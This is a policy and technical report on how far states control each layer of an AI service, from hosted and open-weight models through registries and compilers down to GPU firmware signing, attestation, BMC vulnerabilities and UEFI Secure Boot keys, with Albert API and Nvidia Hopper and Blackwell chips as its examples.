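# Layers of the AI supply chain and where states lose control of them: firmware, signing keys, compilers, registries, cloud and hosted models

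## What are the layers of an AI system, and what does it mean for a state to control one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) service, such as a chat assistant for civil servants, consists of many layers of separate products, each relying on those beneath it. Different companies and volunteer groups make these products, often in different countries. In the chat assistant, a model writes the answers, and software packages from public download sites connect the pieces. A cloud company rents out the machines, and firmware, the software built into the hardware, starts them and manages their chips.

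Governments increasingly treat foreign supply of these parts as a question of sovereignty. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates a "harder" version, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some leverage over the dependencies it accepts. It considers the first unfeasible for most countries and warns that the second can create a false sense of security. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) is more suspicious of the term itself, describing Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, as one of the earliest promoters of "sovereign AI" and arguing that such talk turns sovereignty into something private firms can sell. Both criticisms are good reasons to ask more narrowly which part a state controls and what exactly it can do with that part.

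### From the model down to the operating system

Albert API, for example, is a French state service that public bodies' software uses to send requests to language models. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program make requests of another. Suppose an official asks an assistant built on Albert API to summarise a letter.

The text goes first to a model. The catalogue, Albert API's *Modèles disponibles*, includes gpt-oss-120b, a model with 117 billion parameters from the American company OpenAI, as well as models from Mistral and LightOn in France and BAAI in China. During 2026, Albert API also ran trials of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models have open weights, meaning their makers published the parameters and anyone can run a copy. OpenAI cannot alter the copy of gpt-oss-120b in France. The French operators can retune or replace it, though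 they could not easily repeat the original training. If the official had used a hosted model, which stays on its provider's servers, only the provider could have changed it. Having a copy of a model still gives the operators only limited control. The catalogue warns that the DeepSeek model may censor some answers and recommends it only for writing code.

The model runs in a cloud. Albert API's *Introduction* says Outscale, a French provider, hosts the service under SecNumCloud, the French state's security certification for clouds. It also says the service keeps no record of conversations. Outscale runs the control plane, the part of the cloud that creates, authorises and stops workloads, so it can change or halt this layer.

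Cloud software comes in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The French state writes its own gateway, OpenGateLLM, which receives requests and passes them to models, and its developers can change any line of it. But it also relies on outside software. The inventory in code.gouv.fr's *OpenGateLLM* lists a ready-made Python container image, a package called "openai" fixed at version 1.43.0, and automated build steps on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. OpenGateLLM's *Models* recommends running language models with vLLM, an open-source program that began at the University of California, Berkeley. French engineers may copy and change all of this, but the operators of registries, the services that supply such files, still control what a build receives when it fetches a package by name.

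Much of what arrives is compiled code. People write source code, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Whoever ran the compiler could have altered the result, and reading the source would not reveal the change. The French operators can recompile the programs themselves, but somebody else compiled the compiler they would use and could have altered that too.

The next layer down is the operating system, which on AI servers is almost always Linux. Programmers around the world write Linux, and anyone may modify it. A server's operator can replace it within hours, if the machine will boot the replacement.

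### How a machine decides which software to accept

That condition matters because modern machines check software before they start it. The check begins with a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any size. SHA-384, for example, always produces 384 bits. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint. A hash shows that a file is intact, but an attacker who swaps the file can also swap the published hash.

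A digital signature closes that gap by tying the hash to a secret. In RSA, a common scheme, the signer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, as the public key and keeps a third, *d*, as the signing key. To sign a file with hash *h*, the signer computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. (Real systems pad the hash first.) Anyone can then check the signature by computing *s*^*e* mod *n*, which equals *h* only if someone with *d* signed that exact file. The number *n* is the product of two large primes. Working out *d* from the public key would mean finding those primes, and no publicly known method can do that when *n* is about 3,000 bits long, a size now common.

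The recipient must still know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given organisation. Checking the certificate's signature requires another key, which may need its own certificate, and so on until the chain reaches the root of trust, a component or key that the machine accepts without further checking. Whoever chose the root has indirectly decided whose software the machine will run.

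A valid signature proves that the signer approved a program, but the program may still have flaws. Attackers have bypassed boot checks by using a genuine, signed boot program that contained one.

### Boot software and chip firmware

When a server powers on, boot software starts the hardware and loads the operating system. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes the usual sequence. A hardware root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and the machine then validates each later piece in turn, up to the core of the operating system. The server's manufacturer normally supplies this software and controls its replacement. In EDK II, an open-source code base for boot software, the manufacturer provides both the code that verifies an update and the database of signatures it will accept, according to *Signed Capsule Update*.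 Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers*, a set of US guidelines, says servers must protect the keys used to check updates, because malicious code at this level would have a "unique and privileged position". These signature checks also prevent the server's owner from installing their own firmware, unless the manufacturer has provided a way to install the owner's keys.

The last step down is the firmware of the chips themselves. NIST, the US standards institute, defines firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and survives when the power goes off. OUTSCALE's *NVIDIA GPU* lists the Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) on its French cloud, including the H100 and H200. Both belong to the generation called Hopper, and Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* sets out how a Hopper chip starts:

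1. A small security processor inside the GPU runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. It does this independently of the server's main processor.
2. The driver, the part of the operating system that deals with the GPU, waits for it to finish. It then sends a message giving the location of the next piece of firmware, with a SHA-384 hash, a public key and an RSA signature.
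3. The security processor verifies the signature and, if it is valid, starts that firmware, which in turn authenticates and launches the larger program that manages the GPU.

A key that arrives with the file proves little on its own, so chip makers generally build the accepted key, or its hash, into the chip. Nvidia made each of these parts, and a replacement needs a signature that Nvidia's chip will accept. The official's letter has now passed from a French ministry, through a French cloud, to a processor that starts up under rules set by an American company.

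The layers below firmware are chip manufacturing and energy. American firms design most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them (Singh and Sengupta, 2025, *Sovereign AI*). *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that no country is self-sufficient in chips, since American designers depend on Asian factories, which depend on foreign equipment. Energy is an equally hard limit, because a large training cluster can need hundreds of megawatts. These dependences determine how much computing capacity a state can build and how soon. They are not the focus here because they give outsiders little control over a particular service that is already running. A manufacturer can refuse the next order but has no way to access a chip it has shipped, and a power cut stops domestic and foreign software alike.

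### Four tests of control

Stanford HAI objects that "control" alone is a poor organising idea, because the same control can serve quite different goals. The objection is fair, so this report uses the four separate tests of control below. They were devised for this report and are not an established standard.

- Continuity: the layer keeps working if the foreign supplier stops cooperating.
- Inspection: the state can find out what the layer actually does.
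- Modification: the state can repair, change or replace the layer without the supplier's approval.
- Exclusion: the supplier or its government cannot reach in to read, alter or stop the layer.

The start-up check on that H200's firmware happens entirely inside the server, so the chip would keep booting even if Nvidia cut off contact. The firmware therefore does well on continuity, at least until something needs fixing. It fails on modification because, if French engineers found a security hole and wrote a correct fix, the chip would reject it for lacking an acceptable signature.

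Which result matters more depends on the service. A tax office that must keep operating during a diplomatic dispute needs continuity above all, while an intelligence agency might rather have an outage than let foreigners read its data.

### Legal and operational control

Much of the political argument concerns where a data centre is and who owns it. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) treats these as matters of legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. Cruzes defines operational sovereignty as the ability to observe a system's condition, decide what to do under local conditions, validate the decision and act on it. Legal control gives a state the right to issue an order, but the state needs operational control to make sure the order is carried out.

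Legal authority and practical control can exist without each other. France does not own gpt-oss-120b, but a permissive licence and a local copy let French engineers do nearly anything with it. Conversely, Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course*, describes a state that has full jurisdiction over an essential service but no practical way to change its cloud provider. To leave, it would have to rewrite applications for a different API, move large datasets, replace the systems that identify users, rebuild its customised models and retrain staff. Singh and Sengupta similarly note that laws requiring data to stay in the country do not by themselves prevent a foreign company from accessing or managing it.

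Even legal control can be defined in several ways. Stanford HAI notes that "compute sovereignty" can refer to the territory of the data centre, the nationality of the firm that owns it or the nationality of the chip supplier. For an Nvidia H200 chip at Outscale, the data centre is in France, its owner is French and the chip supplier is American.

Cruzes also holds that "compromised sovereignty at any layer propagates upward", so a weak lower layer limits control of everything above it. He presents this as a design principle in a tutorial paper, without measurements. It seems right as a default, since software can hardly be protected against the chip that runs it, but there are exceptions. A ministry that encrypts its archive before storing it in a foreign cloud, and keeps the key at home, keeps the contents secret from the cloud's operator, though it can still lose the archive.

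### Denying access and watching traffic

The best-known account of how states exploit such positions, Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), predates the current AI boom. In their account, newcomers to an economic network connect to whatever is already well connected, because that is where the other users are, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can collect the information that passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The state can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

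Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send one another payment instructions. European and American banks built it in the 1970s partly because they feared depending on a rival system from a single New York bank. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had become a far larger point of control than the system those banks had feared. The United States and its allies could use it both to watch payments and to shut adversaries out.

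A state needs both jurisdiction over a hub and domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman judged in 2019 that the United States could extract information from internet companies but had no institutions for cutting other countries off the internet, and that European privacy law limited what European governments could collect.

Farrell and Newman criticise Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, theorists of interdependence who expected dependence to run in both directions and lopsided networks to even out over time. Farrell and Newman argue that hubs instead reinforce themselves, and they offer histories of finance and the internet as a plausibility check. Their argument does not cover ordinary commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure.

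The theory fits some layers of AI better than others. A registry or a hosted model is a hub, because every download or question passes through it. Once a model file has been copied to a French disk, there is no flow left to watch or cut. Signed software creates a power that neither effect quite covers. Whoever holds the signing key can send out an update that changes what the machine does, and the machine will accept it as genuine.

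### Four causes of lost control

When an official presses a key and no summary appears, the outage may look the same to the ministry whatever its cause. Which remedies can work depends on that cause.

A supplier may refuse service for reasons of its own. SWIFT once turned away La Poste, the French post office, saying it was not a traditional bank. SWIFT had to widen access under competition law after the European Commission found in 1997 that it held a monopoly. Contracts and second suppliers also help protect against refusal.

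They help much less when the supplier's government compels it to act. A company facing an order from its own state will usually obey, even if its foreign customers then dispute the contract. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. CEPA reports that it lifted the order after several weeks. A second supplier in the same country may receive the same order, so the supplier's nationality matters in this case.

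A willing supplier becomes a danger if an attacker compromises it. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes "poisoned" software repositories, from which AI agents carry malicious code into other programs without detecting it. Buying from a domestic company offers no protection if that company downloads the same packages, but being able to inspect the packages does, provided someone inspects them.

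Infrastructure can also fail by accident. Farrell and Newman give an example from 2008, when a ship's anchor severed two submarine cables near the Egyptian coast and many people across South Asia and the Middle East lost their connections. Spare capacity on another route would have helped, regardless of its owner's nationality.

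## Who decides which firmware an AI server runs?

An AI server contains many small computers besides the processor that runs Linux, each with its own firmware. Nvidia's (2025) update guide for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, lists more than twenty components with separate firmware versions. Nvidia makes many of them. The rest include power supplies from the Taiwanese firms Delta and LiteOn, a Broadcom switch, Intel network cards, and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. Owners download the firmware packages from Nvidia's support portal.

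Most of these parts do one narrow job, but four kinds of processor have wider powers:

- The main processor's security engine is a small separate processor that starts before the cores that run Linux. Intel calls its version the Management Engine, and AMD calls its version the Secure Processor. Each accepts only firmware that its maker has signed.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, install an operating system or update other firmware, and they can reach it even when the server is off.
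- Some network cards are computers too. Nvidia's BlueField cards contain Arm processors that run their own software and handle the server's traffic.
- Each GPU contains several processors that start it, manage it and guard its memory.

Nvidia's *Secure Boot* explains how a BlueField card is made to accept only Nvidia's signatures. Before the card ships, the hash of Nvidia's public key is burned into e-fuses, tiny links in the chip that can't be restored once burned. When the card starts, its unchangeable boot code reads the full public key from ordinary storage, hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. If the two match, the usual chain of signature checks begins. An owner can't get around this by putting a different key in storage, because its hash would not match.

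### How a Hopper or Blackwell GPU starts

A GPU's start-up involves more processors. Linux kernel documentation describes the same sequence for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, in which a security processor checks a small loader sent by the driver, and the loader starts the larger program that manages the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes much of what happens inside an H100.

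Nvidia's Foundation Security Processor has its own firmware, which its read-only boot code checks first. On some boards, a separate security chip from the American company Microchip checks the same firmware again. The driver puts the loader and the larger program, called the resource manager, in the server's ordinary memory. Once the loader has passed its check, it copies the resource manager into the GPU, verifies it and starts it on another processor, the GPU System Processor. From then on, the driver uses the GPU by sending requests to the resource manager.

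The driver therefore delivers the firmware but does not control whether the GPU accepts it. On the previous generation, Ampere, the driver did more: it extracted code from the GPU's flash memory and took several processors through a chain of stages. Owners had no more freedom then, since the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* shows that Ampere's firmware images also carried RSA signatures. But an engineer reading a Hopper driver's source code sees less of the start-up than in an Ampere driver's, because more of it now happens inside the chip.

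### Why an open driver does not change this

Nvidia signs both the loader and the resource manager, according to Gu and colleagues. The GPU presumably holds a fixed reference for Nvidia's key, as BlueField does, although Nvidia does not describe this in its public documents. Altered firmware would therefore need a new signature, which can be made only with Nvidia's private key.

Nvidia publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and anyone can edit and recompile them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, describes the kernel module as the only open-source component of the system they examined. The published source code includes the loader as a ready-made binary, and the driver installs the resource manager as another binary. CUDA, the software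 through which AI programs use the GPU, is also largely closed. An open driver lets engineers read and change the requests that Linux sends to the GPU, but Nvidia's program still controls how the GPU responds.

Owners of some systems can also turn off the GPU System Processor's firmware. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* describes a driver setting that does this and returns the management work to the driver on the main processor. The setting changes where Nvidia's code runs but does not let the owner substitute other code.

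Reading the firmware is difficult too. According to Nvidia's *Security*, the DGX B200 blocks unsigned images, and Nvidia also encrypts the firmware, with a different key for each class. The signature check would prevent unapproved changes even if everyone could read the file. Because of the encryption, an owner who downloads an update also cannot simply take it apart to see what it does.

Signature checks also protect the owner. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium showed that a customer could alter the BMC firmware on a rented cloud server and that the changes would still be there for the next customer. This is much harder on a machine that rejects unsigned firmware. Owners can often add their own keys to Secure Boot, the system that checks Linux, but they have no documented way to make an Nvidia GPU accept firmware they have repaired. They can still choose when to install updates, and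 the DGX B200 guide explains how to force a return to an older release.

### What attestation proves, and to whom

Confidential computing is designed to let a customer, such as a health ministry with patient records, run a model in a cloud whose operator it does not fully trust. The main processor encrypts the memory of the ministry's virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others, using a key that the cloud's software never holds. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV. Nvidia's GPUs have been able to join the protected area since the Hopper generation, but they cannot create one without such a processor.

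Before the ministry sends any records, it needs evidence that the protection is on. Attestation provides that evidence, and Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100.

Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret key in its fuses and a certificate for that key. At start-up, the GPU combines the secret with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports. The verifier, a program in the ministry's virtual machine, requests a report and includes a fresh random number in the request so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report has 64 records, the most useful of which are the hashes of firmware and settings.

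The verifier then checks whether the report can be trusted. It follows a chain of five certificates from the key that signed the report up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also queries an Nvidia online service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then downloads signed lists of the expected hashes from another Nvidia service and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

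The ministry needs the certificates because a signature from an unknown key could come from a program imitating a GPU. It needs the expected hashes because a hash alone doesn't show whether the firmware is good. The ministry could record the hashes from a GPU it already trusted and compare them later, but that would only show whether the firmware had changed. It could also keep copies of Nvidia's lists, although a stored revocation status soon goes out of date.

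All of this protects the ministry from the cloud operator but does very little to protect it from Nvidia, which signs the firmware, certifies the GPU and publishes the hashes that count as correct. If Nvidia signed harmful firmware, willingly or under a government order, the attestation report would still match the published hashes. There is no evidence that Nvidia has done this, but attestation cannot rule it out, so a state that relies on attestation has to trust Nvidia instead of the cloud operator.

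The report also leaves out the driver, which its users may not expect. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user says the check still passed after they loaded a modified kernel module. A reply explains that the GPU reports on the firmware that the driver loads, not on the driver. The main processor's attestation has to cover the driver, as part of the virtual machine's software. A ministry that looked only at the GPU's report could miss a tampered driver, even though the driver handles the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU.

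Large models complicate this further because they run on several GPUs at once. With Hopper, one customer got the whole group of connected GPUs. Blackwell can divide the group among customers, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the links between GPUs as well as on the link to the main processor. The cloud operator still runs the software that configures the switches between GPUs. On the B300, a Blackwell model, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer can verify the main processor's evidence and the GPUs' security mode. The customer cannot yet get attested evidence of which switch software is running or how it routes traffic, and so has to trust the operator on both, though encryption should still keep the contents of the traffic private.

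### What outside researchers could establish

Nvidia's documentation names many of the GPU's security components without explaining precisely what they do. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the system by adding monitoring code to the open kernel modules, intercepting messages between the software and the GPU, and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's talks and patents. They reported their security findings to Nvidia.

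One experiment tested the barrier that keeps the cloud operator away from the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings. The researchers tried to read the whole register space of an H100, about 4.2 million positions. The share of positions that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% with confidential computing off to 0.02% (1,042 positions) with it on, which is good evidence that the barrier works. The researchers could not say what those 1,042 positions do or why they need to stay readable, because Nvidia has not published a description of them.

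They also identified six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. Encryption protected the contents of management commands, but some of the bookkeeping data around them stayed in memory that the operator could read or change. The team concluded that an operator could use this data to learn something about the customer's activity and, in some cases, interfere with it. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones, so someone timing a transfer could infer its size. The team did not report recovering a customer's data.

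The CUDA route carries the most sensitive material, including the customer's data and the model's weights. The researchers could only describe what Nvidia's software should be doing there, because most of the work happens in closed code. They also could not determine which of the GPU's processors produces the attestation report, because Nvidia named one in a talk and another in its patents. Both processors are inside the protected area, so the answer makes little difference to security, but the uncertainty shows how little outsiders can confirm.

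Their tests used a single GPU at a time, so they do not establish how well Blackwell's newer features work. Nvidia did not design the protection to keep the service available, so an operator who controls the server can switch the service off at any time. Nvidia also did not design it to stop an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the connections inside. The protection also depends on the server's main processor, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both AMD's and Intel's technology. Fixing those flaws takes new firmware from AMD or Intel, so a customer who uses confidential computing to avoid depending on a cloud company comes to depend more on prompt updates from chip makers.

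### A flaw in the management controller

Control over firmware matters even when every supplier is friendly. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, BMC software from the American company AMI. An attacker with network access to a vulnerable BMC could take control of it without a valid login, then install malicious software, alter other firmware or damage the hardware. Security programs running in Linux would be unlikely to detect this, because the BMC runs outside the operating system.

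AMI's software for baseboard management controllers (BMCs) is in millions of devices from makers including Dell, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*. Eclypsium confirmed a critical flaw in the software on servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, and found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers exposed to the internet. Many more were exposed to attackers already inside an organisation's internal network.

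AMI wrote a fix, but most owners could not install it until their server's maker had built it into its own firmware and sent that to customers. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using (CISA, 2025). It was the first BMC flaw on the list (Eclypsium, *A Historic First*). US federal agencies had until 16 July to apply their suppliers' remedies or stop using the product (NIST, *CVE-2024-54085*).

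A state that depends on foreign server makers would have had the same wait. Without anyone's approval, though, it could have protected the BMCs by putting them on a separate management network behind a firewall, as Nvidia recommends for the DGX B200. Many operators evidently do not do this. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that the security company runZero had found 86,000 BMCs of various makes exposed to the internet, along with more than a dozen new flaws.

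### Open firmware and other remedies

OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to software such as MegaRAC, would let a state prepare its own fix. IBM already ships it on its Power 11 servers. The management controller on AMD's MI300X, a rival to Nvidia's GPUs, also runs OpenBMC processes, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025).

In practice, the manufacturer usually still decides what runs. When IBM fixed an OpenBMC flaw in 2026, its *Security Bulletin* told customers to install a new release of IBM's firmware. Nvidia's *Appendix* on its BlueField-2 cards likewise tells owners to use an OpenBMC tool to install a signed image. A customer may be able to read the public code and write a fix, but can run it only on a BMC that accepts it. In *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, Engel, Stanley and Reynolds (2019) proposed a design for a widely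 used BMC chip, with an option for the owner to replace the key that the chip accepts and so take over as much of the firmware as possible from the vendor. For a government buying servers, that option is more valuable than the open licence, and it belongs in the purchase contract because it may be impossible to add later.

Open code is not necessarily safer. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC among the affected products, along with those of HPE, Dell and AMI. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws in OpenBMC that September. A state that maintains its own version has to find and fix such flaws itself, or at least follow the project closely enough to adopt its fixes quickly.

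Coreboot does a similar job for the main processor's boot software. Chromebooks and some server boards use it. It reduces the amount of code a state has to take on trust, but on recent Intel machines it still relies on a closed Intel program to set up the memory and chipset. The security engine beneath it, which is the most privileged part of the machine, also still runs Intel's signed firmware.

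Two other projects publish designs for the root of trust itself. OpenTitan, from Google and the British non-profit lowRISC, is a design for a security chip, and Google announced in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton had begun production. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that chip makers can build into processors and GPUs. Experts anywhere can examine both designs, but proving that a finished chip matches its design is much harder. Nobody can add either one to a GPU that has already shipped.

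An open root of trust also does not determine who must sign the firmware. Caliptra requires the vendor to sign its firmware and allows the owner to require a second signature. The owner can then block a version, but cannot install one that the vendor has refused to sign. This would help a state worried about unwanted updates, but not one that needs an urgent repair after its supplier has withdrawn.

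Source-code escrow is a contractual remedy in which the supplier deposits its code with a third party, which releases it if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. To build and install firmware from that code, the state would also need the build tools and a signing key that its machines accept. A supplier is unlikely to deposit its main signing key, since anyone who obtained it could sign firmware for all of the supplier's customers. A separate key for one customer's machines would be safer, but the manufacturer would have to provide for it before delivery. The contract would also have to list a government export order as a reason for release, and an escrow agent in the supplier state might be subject to the same order.

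Some governments have instead asked to inspect the code. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Britain where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment under government oversight. They found serious engineering weaknesses. But in 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, in part because inspectors could not be sure that the source code they read matched the software running in British networks. An inspection centre for GPU firmware would need Nvidia's consent and a way to confirm that the source code matches the firmware running on the servers.

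### Firmware under the four tests

The server would still start without its suppliers' support, but it would become more dangerous to use with each new unfixed flaw. Attestation would be affected sooner, because the standard procedure uses Nvidia's online services. A ministry that runs its own server could do without attestation for a while. A ministry that relies on confidential computing in someone else's cloud could lose the assurance that attestation provides, even while the GPUs still worked normally.

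A state can read the kernel modules, OpenBMC's public code and the published root-of-trust designs, and researchers can learn a good deal by watching how a GPU behaves. But neither can read the resource manager's source code or trace everything CUDA does with a customer's data.

The state has the least control over modification. It can change the driver, and it can change the BMC's software if it bought a machine that accepts its key. It cannot fix the GPU's own firmware without Nvidia, and none of the open projects changes that for chips already in use.

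Some parties are harder for a state to keep out than others. An isolated management network and prompt updates help a great deal against criminals and foreign intelligence services. Confidential computing adds useful but incomplete protection against a cloud operator. The supplier is the hardest to exclude, since its signed updates can replace the firmware that enforces every other protection. A state that runs its own servers can refuse updates it has not tested, but until it installs them, attackers can exploit the flaws they would fix. Whether an exporting government could use the supplier's position to track or disable chips is a separate question.

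## Who holds the keys that approve boot software and updates?

A server's owner can often change the Secure Boot keys, which determine which operating system the server will start, but cannot change the keys built into a GPU. Secure Boot is part of UEFI, the industry standard for boot software. On a new server, its keys come from the manufacturer and Microsoft, even if the machine will only run Linux.

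### The four stores

Secure Boot keeps its keys in four stores in the server's firmware. The NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), from the US signals intelligence agency, defines them:

- The allowed list (db) holds certificates and hashes for boot programs that may run.
- The forbidden list (dbx) holds certificates and hashes for programs that may not run, usually because someone has found a flaw in them.
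- The Key Exchange Keys (KEKs) verify changes to the two lists.
- The Platform Key (PK) verifies changes to the KEKs. Each machine has only one, and its holder can change the lists as well.

Before a boot program runs, the firmware checks it against the forbidden list and blocks it if it matches. Otherwise, the firmware runs it only if it matches the allowed list. The PK and the KEKs govern only who may edit these lists.

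The manufacturer normally holds the PK. Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro each have their own, according to Eclypsium. Microsoft and the manufacturer normally both hold KEKs, and the allowed list contains Microsoft's certificates for Windows and for other companies' software. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, from the Linux firmware update project fwupd, lists the keys on one Lenovo ThinkPad. The PK certificate gives Lenovo's address in Yokohama, Japan, and the KEK store has one certificate from Lenovo and two from Microsoft in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains that anyone with a KEK can change the lists. Either company could therefore forbid a program that the other had approved.

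### Why Microsoft signs the first Linux program

Linux comes in versions called distributions, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux. A distribution could ask every hardware maker in the world to add its certificate to the allowed list. It is much easier to use Microsoft's, which is already in almost every PC and server with an Intel or AMD processor. Most distributions therefore start through a small program called shim:

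1. The distribution builds a shim with its own certificate inside and submits it for public review. Specialists from the Linux world check it.
2. If they approve it, Microsoft signs it.
3. When the server starts, the firmware checks Microsoft's signature and runs the shim.
4. The shim checks the next programs, the boot loader and the Linux kernel, against the distribution's certificate.

The distribution can then release new kernels without asking Microsoft, and only has to return for a new signature when shim itself changes. Shim also has its own list of certificates, called Machine Owner Keys. A ministry could use this list to approve a kernel it had compiled itself, though the server would still start through a shim that Microsoft had signed.

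Steve McIntyre, a Debian developer and member of the review team, writes in *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (2026) that Microsoft's position as gatekeeper is "very unpopular in some quarters" but a fact of life.

### What expired in 2026

Microsoft issued its original Secure Boot certificates in 2011, and all of them expired in 2026. Microsoft gives these dates and replacements:

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What its key signed | 2023 replacement |
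|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Shim, other companies' boot programs, and start-up code on add-in cards | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for boot programs, Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

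Some people feared that machines with the old certificates would stop working. In 2025 the Linux news site LWN wrote that Linux users with Secure Boot relied on a Microsoft key that would expire that September. Matthew Garrett called this "either misleading or just plain wrong" in *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you*.

Computers kept starting after the certificates expired. UEFI firmware ignores expiry dates when it checks a signature, according to *Microsoft UEFI CA rotation* from Canonical, the British company that makes Ubuntu, so a shim that Microsoft signed in 2020 still starts. In late October, after the last expiry date had passed, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that computers without the new certificates were still starting. Debian (2026) said that machines with buggy firmware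 might be exceptions.

Microsoft has stopped using the old keys for new signatures, and since 27 June it has been able to sign a new shim only with the 2023 key. When someone next finds a serious flaw in shim, the repaired version will not start on a server that lacks the new certificate. Red Hat, the American company behind Red Hat Enterprise Linux, warns that the server's owner will then have to keep using the flawed shim or turn Secure Boot off.

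A server without Microsoft's new KEK will also reject new entries for the forbidden list. In 2020, for example, researchers found a flaw called BootHole in the most common Linux boot loader. Attackers could have used old, correctly signed copies of the boot loader to get around Secure Boot on any machine whose forbidden list didn't yet block those copies.

The PK did not expire, so a manufacturer that still supports an old server model can use it to approve Microsoft's new KEK on those machines. Eclypsium's description of a permanent gap on machines that missed the deadline therefore seems too strong.

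### What distributions and manufacturers had to do

A common rule of thumb is to start replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which for these certificates was around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 but did not start signing shims with them until October 2025, eight months before the old shim certificate expired.

During those eight months Microsoft returned two copies of each approved shim, one signed with each key. Developers could put both signatures on a single file that would start on old and new machines. Five weeks before the deadline, McIntyre wrote that the review team had expected a rush of submissions and was surprised that none had come. Some large distributions met the deadline. By 10 June, Red Hat had released shims with both signatures for all supported versions of its system from RHEL 8 onwards, according to its *Secure Boot Certificate Changes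 in 2026*. A state with its own national distribution would have faced the same deadline and review.

Hardware makers had to get the new certificates onto machines they had already sold, either by including them in a firmware update or by using their PK to sign Microsoft's new KEK and publishing the result for tools such as fwupd to install. Eclypsium says Dell had updated its 14th- to 16th-generation PowerEdge servers by the end of 2025 but would not update the 12th and 13th, which it no longer supports. On some HP and Fujitsu machines, changing the lists separately had caused boot failures, so owners had to wait for new firmware first.

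Even a successful change to the allowed list could lock owners out of their encrypted disks. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that releases the disk-encryption key only if the machine's boot settings match a stored record. Changing the list breaks the match, so Red Hat told administrators to adjust the TPM's settings before restarting.

Owners who did nothing may notice the consequences gradually. Canonical warned that Ubuntu updates from the last quarter of 2026 would need the 2023 certificate, and that machines without it might become unable to install other updates too. Some new computers have the reverse problem, because they trust only the 2023 certificates and will not start from older Linux installation discs.

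### Enrolling a state's own Platform Key

A state can avoid much of this by replacing the keys. On most machines, an administrator can clear the manufacturer's PK in the firmware menu, which turns Secure Boot off. The administrator can then install the state's own PK, KEKs and lists and turn Secure Boot back on. Debian notes that the 2026 change did not affect people who used only their own keys.

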